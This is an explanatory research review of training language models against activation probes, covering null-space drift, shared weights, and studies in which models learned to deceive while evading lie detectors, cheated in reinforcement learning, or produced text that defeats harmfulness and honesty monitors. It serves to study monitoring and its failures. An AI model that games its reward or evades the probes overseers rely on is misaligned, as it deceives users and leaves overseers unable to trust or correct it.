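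Their theorem concerns efficient states, in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the feasible states are bounded, then for any efficient state there is a proxy that increases with every attribute, yet optimising it leads to a state no better for people than that one. In the recommendation example, the worst efficient state has one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, for a utility of 10. A simple weighted sum can also reduce utility a lot. If it counts revenue ten times and each other attribute once, its best state has revenue at 9.85 and the others at 0.99. Utility is then 12.81, lower than when the proxy ignored two attributes.

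Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that probability, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. The theorem also describes what happens as optimisation continues without limit, so a policy may never reach the bad state if training stops earlier.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

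(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. In the recommendation example, this is 1/(2sᵢ), so scarce attributes have the highest sensitivity. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves utility.

When revenue and engagement are at 1 and diversity and well-being are at 7, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.07 respectively, so the designers should use revenue and engagement. If the system overshoots, with revenue and engagement at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3.74, the sensitivities become 0.083 and 0.134. The designers should then switch to diversity and well-being, which moves all four back towards 5.

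The result requires that the system doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system could destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The system also has to change the world slowly compared with the time between updates. The designers need to know the sensitivity of the attributes they left out, but in practice they can't correct for a quality that nobody has noticed is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that holding the ignored attributes constant prevents the harm, but this too requires a way to tell whether those attributes have changed.

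### When the seen and unseen parts share weights

Competition explains why a policy's answers might get worse in ways that the reward omits. A penalty that pushes h only along w can move h in other directions for a different reason. Training changes the network's weights, and each weight usually affects many entries of h.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the weights, with one row for each entry of h. With λ = 1, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is Jᵀw. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀw. For a small step, this changes the activation by approximately

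Δh = −ηJJᵀw = −ηKw

where K = JJᵀ. Each off-diagonal entry of K measures how far two entries of h depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero if they depend on different weights, or if the shared effects cancel out.

The score changes by −ηwᵀKw, which equals −η times the squared length of Jᵀw, so a small step never raises the score. The unseen part of h stays the same only if Kw is parallel to w. Suppose w = (1, 0), so the probe reads only the first entry of h, and K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then Kw = (2, 1), and the unseen entry changes half as much as the seen one. If K is diagonal, the unseen entry doesn't change.

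Two networks that make the same predictions can have different K if they compute their outputs differently. In Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's example, gradient descent on the four matrix entries moves one coordinate of the predicted direction half as fast as gradient descent on the three-number version.

They also looked for information building up in the null space during training on three image tasks. They drew 256 random directions, projected them into the null space of the finished model's readout, and tracked the activations along them during training. They then measured how well the activation along a single direction predicted the finished model's errors on individual examples. The average share of variance explained rose from 1.7% to 5.2% for estimating surface orientation and from 0.1% to 1.0% for filling in a missing part of an image. It stayed near zero for image classification.

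These results fit the idea that shared weights carry task information into the null space, but the effect was small and didn't appear in every task. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk didn't measure K, so they can't attribute the changes to shared weights. They also defined the null space from the final readout. The readout was different earlier in training, so the loss could then have acted directly on some directions in this null space.

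### How a score can fall while the behaviour stays

Suppose a probe reads the first entry of h, but the second entry determines whether the model deceives the user. Both entries start at 4. Developers penalise the probe's score until it reaches 0, while K stays constant.

| Rows of K | Probe's score after training | Entry that controls deception |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
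| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 0 | 6 |

When the two entries share weights that affect both in the same direction, the penalty also reduces deception. When K is diagonal, the score drops to zero but the model stays as deceptive as before (decoupling). When the shared weights have opposite effects on the two entries, the penalty makes the model more deceptive.

In the diagonal case, the score fell because the activation moved along w. Its component in the null space did not change. The deception was already there, so it would be misleading to say that the model moved it into the null space.

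Fitting a probe finds features that predict a label, whether or not they cause the behaviour, so a developer could end up with a probe whose direction barely affects the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures a direction's causal role by taking the activation's coordinate along it from one input, inserting it into another and recording how much the output changes. It reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour directions that have little effect on the output under this kind of intervention. The penalty discourages a probe from relying on directions in which activations hardly vary, because those directions need large weights to affect its prediction. If the output barely depends on the probe's direction, training can lower the probe's score with little effect on behaviour.

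Decoupling becomes more likely if another part of training rewards the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the task reward pushes the deception entry up with strength 1, while the probe penalty pushes the score down with strength λ. If K has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), one step changes the activation by

Δh = ηK(−λ, 1) = η(1 − 2λ, 2 − λ)

With λ = 1, the score falls and deception rises by the same amount. With λ = 3, both fall.

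In practice, developers may stop penalising a score once it is below a threshold. An average penalty strength of 1/2 is enough to hold the score steady at the threshold. Deception then grows by 1.5η per step, compared with 2η without a penalty. Shared weights slow the growth in this example but do not stop it. They would stop it only if every change in the deception entry required a matching change in the score, in which case K would not be invertible.

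### Drift without a direction

Training also changes activations for reasons unrelated to the score. The random choice of training examples adds noise to every step, and learning a new skill changes features used in many other tasks. If the loss doesn't depend on a direction, it doesn't correct changes along that direction, so they can accumulate.

Suppose noise moves an activation with 4,096 entries by about 0.01 along each axis at every step, independently each time. After 10,000 steps, the activation will typically have moved about 1 along any given direction and about 64 in total. If w has length 1, the score will also have changed by about 1. Most of the movement is outside w only because there are so many other directions. The movement along a direction that controls deception would also be about 1, and it would be as likely to reduce deception as to increase it. A large movement outside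 w is therefore not evidence that training has exploited the null space, although it can still make a frozen probe unreliable.

Weight decay has the opposite effect, because it shrinks whatever the loss does not maintain. If weight decay removes 0.1% of V at each step in a single layer h = Vx, the part of h that the head does not read halves about every 693 steps, because it gets no gradient from the loss. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, proves a more general result for image networks trained with a linear head. Assuming that training favours solutions with small norms, the activations vary only in directions that the head reads, in the limit of infinite training.

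For a reward head with a single output, this would mean that activations end up varying along only one direction. The network could then lose information about a quality that the head omits, which would make the omission harder to repair later. But to predict text, a policy with a probe needs many of the directions that the probe ignores, so the policy's own training maintains them.

### Using a probe only as a reward

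Developers can train a policy against a probe in two ways. They can put the score in the loss and let the gradient pass through the probe, which pushes the activations along −w as described above. Or they can subtract the score from the reward in reinforcement learning and treat it as a fixed number. A simple update for an answer y to a prompt x is then

Δweights = ηR ∇log π(y|x)

where R is the reward minus the probe's penalty and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes the answer. The vector w affects R but does not otherwise appear in the update. Researchers disagree about how much this protects the activations.

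The argument that it does protect them starts from the fact that the same policy can use many different internal coordinates. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that we can rotate a transformer's activations by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing its output, as long as we adjust the weights to match. Take a block of the network that computes F(h) = W₂σ(W₁h), where σ here stands for the block's nonlinear step. Replace W₁ with W₁Qᵀ and W₂ with QW₂. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the rotated activation Qh gives

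QW₂σ(W₁QᵀQh) = QF(h)

Every later activation rotates in the same way, and a matching change to the final layer cancels the rotation. The model produces the same text with the same probabilities, but a frozen probe can give that text a different score. For instance, a quarter turn changes h = (3, 4) to (−4, 3), so with w = (1, 0) the score goes from 3 to −4.

If this rotation is made gradually, the probability of every answer stays the same, so the derivative of log π along the path is zero. The update above is a multiple of the gradient of log π, so it has no component along the path. The reward update therefore does not tend to lower the score by rotating the activations while leaving the text unchanged, whereas a gradient that passes through the probe generally does.

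This result requires the rotation to preserve lengths, because RMSNorm divides by the length of the activation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm does not allow every rotation, since subtracting the mean treats one direction differently from the others. We first have to rewrite a LayerNorm network in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm. The result is also limited to plain gradient steps, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can give the update a component along the path.

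The policy's activations cause its outputs, and the same weights determine both. Training that makes an answer more likely therefore also strengthens the computation that produced it. The generated text then becomes input for later tokens and affects their activations. If the policy ever writes a deceptive answer that earns a high task reward and a low probe score, reinforcement learning will make similar answers more likely.

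The increase in missed deception depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. Suppose the reference model gives honest answers 90% of the time and deceptive answers 10% of the time, and the probe misses one in every thousand deceptive answers. Honest answers have a total reward of 0.5, deceptive answers the probe misses have 1, and deceptive answers it catches have −1. The best policy again weights each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's total reward. With β = 0.1, missed deception rises from 0.01% of answers to 1.6%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 71%.

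Both arguments can be right, because they concern different changes. The rotation argument is about the score of a fixed text, and the KL penalty example is about which texts the policy writes. The policy in that example becomes more deceptive even if the probe gives every text the same score as before. The rotation argument doesn't show that the scores of fixed texts will stay the same, because an update that makes an answer more likely changes shared weights, which can move the activation along w as a side effect.

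Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether the reward method or the gradient method is riskier. One found the reward method less concerning because no gradient passes through the probe, though the method could still break the probe. Another guessed that the reward method would be worse because its effects would carry over to other probes, whereas a gradient through one probe would mainly disable that probe. If the second commenter is right, probes not used in training should lose more accuracy under the reward method than under the gradient method.

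## Training against a probe: evasion or real change

When developers train a model to lower a probe's score, the score usually falls. If the unwanted behaviour falls too, training has produced a real change. If only the score falls, the result is evasion, meaning decoupling caused by training against the probe. The word doesn't imply that the model intends to hide anything. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer "circumvention" to avoid suggesting intent, because gradient descent just changes whatever lowers the loss.

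### How experiments tell them apart

A probe's score falls whether the model evades the probe or really changes its behaviour, so researchers need another measure of behaviour. Usually they have a second language model judge the replies. After training, they also test the frozen probe they trained against, a refitted probe, and sometimes a held-out probe that they fitted beforehand but didn't use in training.

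| Unwanted behaviour | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Works | Works | Real change, and the old monitor is still usable |
| Falls | Fails | Works | Real change, but the monitor needs refitting |
| Continues | Fails | Works | Evasion that a new linear probe can expose |
| Continues | Fails | Fails | Evasion that this kind of linear probe cannot expose |

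How a policy can evade a probe also depends on which network the probe reads. If it reads the policy, the probe's score can fall because the policy writes text that the probe scores incorrectly, or because the policy's activations have drifted. Some researchers pass the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there. Drift in the policy's activations then has no effect on the score, so the policy can evade the probe only through its text.

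### A lie detector that reads the original model

Raters who don't check the facts may prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and careful checking is expensive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) consider a developer who pays for careful checks on a few replies, trains a lie detector on them, and uses it to flag suspicious replies among the rest.

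The dataset used to test this has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

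The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. The paper simulated the raters' choices on the rest by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the usual preference formula, a rater picks an undetected lie over the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5%.

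They trained policies on these choices with two algorithms. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the reward model's scores for several replies to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply in each existing pair more likely relative to the other. GPT-4o then judged whether the policies' answers to new questions were deceptive. Its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

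With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended heavily on the detection rate, the share of lies that the detector caught. A policy trained with a 95% detection rate lied in 8% of its replies, while one trained with a 57% rate lied in 93%. Deception jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates, and their deception rose gradually as detection got worse.

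The GRPO policies did not simply lie at random and hope for the best. If the detector catches a share t of typical lies, the average reward for a typical lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie earns more than the reward of 1 for the truth only if t, the chance that the lie is detected, is below one-third. At a detection rate of 70%, a typical lie earns −0.1, so policies that lied almost constantly at that rate must have found lies that the detector catches much less often than most. Almost all replies from the policy trained at 57% scored below the detector's threshold, which confirms this for that policy.

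Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. A GRPO policy samples several replies to the same question, so training can favor the lies with the highest reward. DPO has only one pair of replies per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes an undetected lie. The DPO policies lied at roughly the rate at which the simulated raters preferred lies. Cundy and Gleave also gave GRPO a more powerful reward model, trained on the true rewards. The policies generally became more deceptive at a given detection rate, which fits the exploration explanation.

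The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, policies trained with a penalty strength β below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of their replies, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At a detection rate of about 90%, β made much less difference, apparently because too few lies went undetected for the reward model to learn from them. Very weak penalties also made the replies degenerate. At β = 0.001 they all followed the same template, which a person reading a few of them would probably have noticed.

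The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so all of this evasion happened through the text. The experiment therefore could not measure drift, and a probe on the policy's own activations might have caught the lies. The original detector still had some use, because many of the deceptive replies scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms.

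Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, algorithms with little exploration, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The exact thresholds probably depend on their dataset, and on Llama, which Meta had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models use weaker and weaker KL penalties, so the protection of a strong penalty may not be available in practice.

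### Rewards from a frozen copy

Rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the model can also work well. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to correct its own hallucinations (false claims presented as fact). One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The policy then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and other probes score its retractions and corrections. These scoring probes read the original model's activations as it processes the policy's text. They use attention to combine information from several tokens, so they are not simple linear readouts.

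Training against a probe is appealing because it costs less. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained policy making fewer errors before any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing its answer, which seems to make the policy more careful about later claims. The remaining 13 came from the errors that the corrections resolved. Without the training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit came from using probes as monitors.

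Prasad and colleagues checked whether the policy had found a shortcut. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it had not just become vaguer. The scoring probes also selected equally good corrections when they read the policy's activations instead of the original model's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so an error that Gemini consistently misses would not show up in either. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the desired behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but that more training might change this.

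Other researchers use the same safeguard. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen reference model to score training tasks that a policy writes, so the policy cannot raise its reward by shifting its own activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen model to withhold rewards when a model's written reasoning seems to continue after it could already answer correctly. Cundy and Gleave's experiment showed that a policy can still find text that the probe misjudges under this arrangement.

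### Toxic replies

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested what happens to several kinds of probe after training. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not, and the probes learned to predict this label from the average activation over a reply.

For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. A comparison run used the text classifier instead of the probe to select the replies. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

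| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell in all three runs, and the probes used in training still worked, so this looks like real change. Training with the text classifier did slightly better than training with the probes, but with 100 test comments, the difference between 11% and 14% is only three replies. The comparison also favoured the text classifier, because it both selected the training pairs and scored the results.

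Oddly, probes worked better after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the policy has to distinguish replies that the probe scored differently, which encourages it to keep the features the probe reads. The DPO loss contains only the texts and their probabilities. The probe affects training only by choosing the pairs, and no gradient pushes the activations along w. The lack of such a gradient could explain why the probes kept working, but not why they worked less well after training with the text classifier.

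In that run, the refitted probes also did worse than the held-out ones, although refitting to the current activations should have helped. Chance may explain both results, since Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and describe their results as noisy.

They also sent a gradient through a frozen probe, training the model to imitate toxic comments while adding the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. Training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without this penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in training had AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958, slightly below the 0.974 of the run without the penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. This may indicate mild evasion, but the penalty barely affected the behaviour or the probes, so the test was weak.

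### Frozen probes and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, applied much more optimization pressure to the probes. Probe scores were the only training signal for better behaviour, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

To study harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, which had no training in refusing dangerous requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused them after an edit to its weights. At each step, the model wrote replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe gave each token a score s, where a positive score meant "harmful". For a single probe, the loss was the average over tokens of

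max(0, 1 + s)

This is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The gradient passed through the probe into the model. Libon and colleagues compared three ways of treating the probe:

- A frozen probe stayed as it was before training.
- A continuously updated probe kept learning after each step. They passed the same labelled texts through the current model and adjusted the probe's existing weights to fit the new activations.
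- A retrained probe started again from scratch after each step.

They also compared a single linear probe with a "polytope" of 16 probes, which flags a token if any of them does. In the harmfulness experiments, they focused on a polytope that reads nonlinear features of the activation.

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean more usable help with a harmful request. Training had shifted the activations of both harmful and harmless replies along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary.

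Suppose a monitor flags replies that score above 0. Two harmful replies score 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score −1 and −2. If training lowers every score by 4, the harmful replies score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −5 and −6. The monitor now flags none of the replies, but its AUROC is still 1 because the harmful replies still score higher than the harmless ones. Researchers who report only AUROC would miss this failure, although lowering the threshold would fix it.

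With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. These probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training as they followed the changing activations. Updating likely worked in part because a shift that affects all texts equally stops helping once the next update moves the boundary by the same amount. The score then stays low only if the activations behind the model's replies become more like those of harmless texts, and these activations also help determine what the model writes next. Retrained probes gave similar results, so refitting the probe mattered more than how it was refitted.

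Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for honesty against continuously updated probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one test, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model made up stories about whistleblowers and suppressed documents, although it answered correctly when asked without pressure. After training against a polytope, the model stated firmly that the dinosaur was real.

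The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference between the two polytopes is about five answers. The researchers selected each model's best checkpoint by its MASK score, which probably inflates the figures somewhat. Even so, the increase from 0.47 is large, and the model's performance on general benchmarks hardly changed.

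### What the models wrote instead

The selected versions of the models that Libon and colleagues trained with updated probes were less harmful, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Some responses reinterpreted the request. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama replied that "bomb" can mean a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others seemed to comply but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text, such as one sentence repeated over and over or a numbered list with empty items.

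This is another consequence of what a readout omits. The probe penalised activations that looked harmful, but the loss did not require the model to refuse harmful requests clearly or even to answer them coherently. The general benchmarks do not reveal the problem because they contain ordinary questions. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

Libon and colleagues also used the refusal-removing edit on the trained models, and harmfulness changed by only −0.03 to +0.07. In the standard Llama model, the edit raised it from 0.09 to 0.76. The trained models already refused rarely, so the edit had little to remove. This supports the claim that training had changed their behaviour, but through something other than refusal.

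### Whether a new probe still works

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the selected checkpoints. Before training, such probes had AUROCs of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama.

| Training probe | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, polytope | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
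| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Harmfulness therefore remained linearly readable, even in the runs where the model had evaded a frozen probe. For honesty, new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. These figures are from the best layer in each model. In the retrained condition, some later layers became harder to read.

The results also come from existing labelled texts, which the researchers passed through the trained model to check whether a probe could tell them apart. They show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. A monitor, however, has to catch the harmful replies that the model itself still writes. New probes did much worse on MASK, where the honesty gains were measured, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.72. Training did not cause this, since the figure for the original model was only 0.73, but it means that a probe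 of this kind would have been a weak monitor in that setting even before training.

### Gradient or reward

Fel and colleagues tested how much the effect of training against a probe depends on the gradient. In one experiment, they used a probe to discourage a model from cheating to earn reward during reinforcement learning. When the gradient passed through the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, even when training had suppressed the cheating. A refitted linear probe could still detect the cheating.

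Training against a probe can improve a model's behaviour while making the original probe a less reliable monitor. In the runs that Fel and colleagues evaluated, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

They also returned to Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment and took rewards from a difference-of-means probe on a frozen copy of the initial model. At the same level of general performance, this probe produced less harmful models than the continuously updated probes they tested, and the models were easier to monitor. This result weakens the conclusion that probes must be continually updated to be useful in training. A frozen probe may be good enough if the policy cannot affect the score by shifting its own activations.

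Using the score only as a reward therefore seems to damage the original probe less than using a gradient does. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a reward penalty alone can still lead to evasion through both text and activations.

Refitting a probe does not always restore a monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that learned to cheat at coding tasks during reinforcement learning. A refitted probe for that kind of cheating still separated cheating code from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. In image models, Fel and colleagues found that removing a concept linearly, for instance with LEACE, can leave information that a quadratic probe recovers, as we would expect if the concept is linearly guarded but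 still present. In most of their settings, though, a refitted linear probe was enough to recover the information.

In all of these experiments, evasion was a by-product of training. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that an adversary can also defeat activation monitors deliberately, although doing so reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

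### The dispute over training on model internals

In a 2025 essay, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally, and probes are among its basic tools. Libon and colleagues describe his position as being that developers should never use interpretability signals for training. The concern is that a model could learn to evade the tools people use to audit it, without behaving any better.

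Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). He does not know whether using it in the most capable models would do more good than harm, and thinks only research can settle this. Internals might let developers train for things that are hard to specify through outputs, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because the model knows someone is watching. He also thinks critics apply an uneven standard, because all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour and people generally accept this when the proxy is the model's output.

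The objection he takes most seriously is that developers should keep interpretability as a test set and never use it for training. One commenter on his essay explained that developers who train on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they may have no independent check left.

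Nanda replied that a model's internals can be checked in many different ways. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. He also doubts that interpretability is ready to be a test set, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

The refitted probes in these experiments support Nanda's reply, but refitting requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Researchers can easily collect toxic comments, though they may have no examples of a kind of deception that nobody has noticed yet. Developers must then rely on probes fitted to other examples, and the work on coding tasks suggests that these general probes degrade most.

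Nanda is more worried about refitting probes during training than about using a frozen one. After each refit, training pushes against whatever makes the concept readable at that point, and he expects this to eventually make the concept impossible to probe for. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a model has only ever moved a concept to a new linear direction, it will probably do the same next time.

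So far, the commenter's prediction has held up better. After Libon and colleagues trained against updated and retrained probes, new linear probes worked almost as well as before. But the training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and Nanda's concern is about damage that builds up over time. Libon and colleagues agree with him that the question needs more research.

The two sides also disagree about how soon training against probes will matter. Nanda thinks leading labs won't change their training systems without a large benefit, because doing so would take so much work. A commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work.

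Some critics object less to the research than to companies that might sell the technique to leading AI developers. Their main example is Goodfire, whose researchers wrote both *Features as Rewards* and the study by Fel and colleagues. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the company's aim as using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. The company therefore has an interest in showing that this is safe, although Fel and colleagues report the cases where the original probe failed.

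One critic expects labs to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring, and thinks labs should instead have to show that it doesn't. Nanda answered that such damage would be easy to demonstrate, but that critics would also need to show that the damaged tools were worth protecting. He said this was easier to argue for written reasoning, which people can read. Apart from probes that detect misuse, he wrote, researchers have not really shown that model internals do anything important yet.

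## Measuring change outside the monitored directions

Nanda's answer to his critics assumes that researchers can still examine a model's internals in other ways once a probe stops working. To do so, they need measurements that cover the directions that don't affect the probe's score. The simplest one compares an activation's total movement with the part of that movement that does affect the score.

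### The seen share and its chance level

Researchers can run the same text through a model before and after training and subtract the old activation from the new one, at the same layer and token. If Δh is the difference, then

seen share = (w·Δh)² / (|w|² |Δh|²)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the movement and w. It is 1 if the activation moved exactly along w and 0 if it moved only within the null space.

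Almost any movement has a large unseen share, so a large unseen share is not evidence that training avoided or exploited the probe. Suppose w has length 1 and an activation with 4,096 entries moves a distance of 10, with a component of 0.5 along w. The seen share is 0.5²/10², or 0.25%, and the other 99.75% is unseen. The average seen share of a random movement is 1/4,096, or about 0.024%, so this movement's seen share is about ten times the random average. A random movement of length 10 typically changes the score by about 0.16, and changes it by 0.5 or more only about once in 700 tries.

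A seen share far below the chance level would be more suspicious, but a single low value is weak evidence because about a quarter of random movements have a seen share less than a tenth of the average.

The chance level of 1/4,096 also assumes that activations are equally likely to move in every direction, but training may move them mainly in a few. If the movement spreads evenly over a 100-dimensional space that contains w, the chance level is 1%, and a seen share of 0.25% is below it. Control directions from the same model give a fairer baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses 38 of them, built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", to judge whether a direction for harmful requests had turned unusually far. Researchers could compute the seen share for each control direction and check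 whether w's share is unusual.

The scale of each entry also matters, because a few entries of an activation are often much larger than the rest and can dominate any measure of length or angle. When Tsatsos compared directions in raw activations, the cosine between the old and new directions in one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation in the original model avoids this problem, as long as the researcher multiplies the matching weight in w by the same number.

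It also helps to split the movement into its average over all texts and the remainder for each text. The average changes every score by the same amount, which is how the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed. Only the remainder can change the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

### How far training moves activations

Du, Tang and colleagues (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the original model and the later checkpoints, so each of its features stood for the same direction throughout. To compare two checkpoints, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. At layer 27, near the output, this overlap with the original model fell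 steadily from 1 to 0.716.

They also trained separate dictionaries at five depths and measured the largest change in any feature's average activation at each depth. It was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, so the largest changes were near the output. Elsewhere they list changes of up to 0.81 for single features after GRPO, so the depth figures are probably comparable only with one another.

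A dictionary also misses some changes. This one left slightly more than half of the activation variance unexplained, and neither measure would detect a change in that portion.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how far a single direction turned between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO. In each model, Nabi found the direction that separates 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions, once by difference of means and once by fitting a probe. Across layers, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 for the difference of means and 0.445 for the probes, or a turn of about 63 degrees. Probes fitted to each model still separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

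The probes may have turned partly because of how they were fitted. When a task is this easy, many directions separate the groups perfectly, and even within the original model the two methods gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.85. But the data fully determine the difference of means, and it turned just as far.

The activations as a whole also moved a lot. The average cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was 0.987 at the first layer and 0.489 at the last. This movement peaked at a different layer from the turn in the direction, although Nabi treats the two measures as agreeing closely. The direction had turned furthest around layer 15 of 28 and had partly turned back by the last layer, where the activations had moved most.

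Reinforcement learning does not always change activations this much. Tsatsos found cosines of at least 0.9998 between the original activations and those of some checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, which is too little change for a useful test of old probes. Distillation, here meaning training on reasoning written by a stronger model, gave cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. Nabi measured a much larger change, but in one small model with an outside checkpoint, so differences other than GRPO may have contributed.

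*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to change a model less than supervised training does. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from answers it generates itself, so an update mainly makes some of those answers more likely and others less. Supervised training can teach it to give answers it would never have written. In their experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than supervised models that performed equally well on the new task.

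They also tested whether the size of the change in activations predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image network, it explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured distance, while the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. The activations of two networks can therefore change by the same amount while the networks forget very different amounts, so distance should not be treated as a measure of harm.

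### Why overall similarity and direction can disagree

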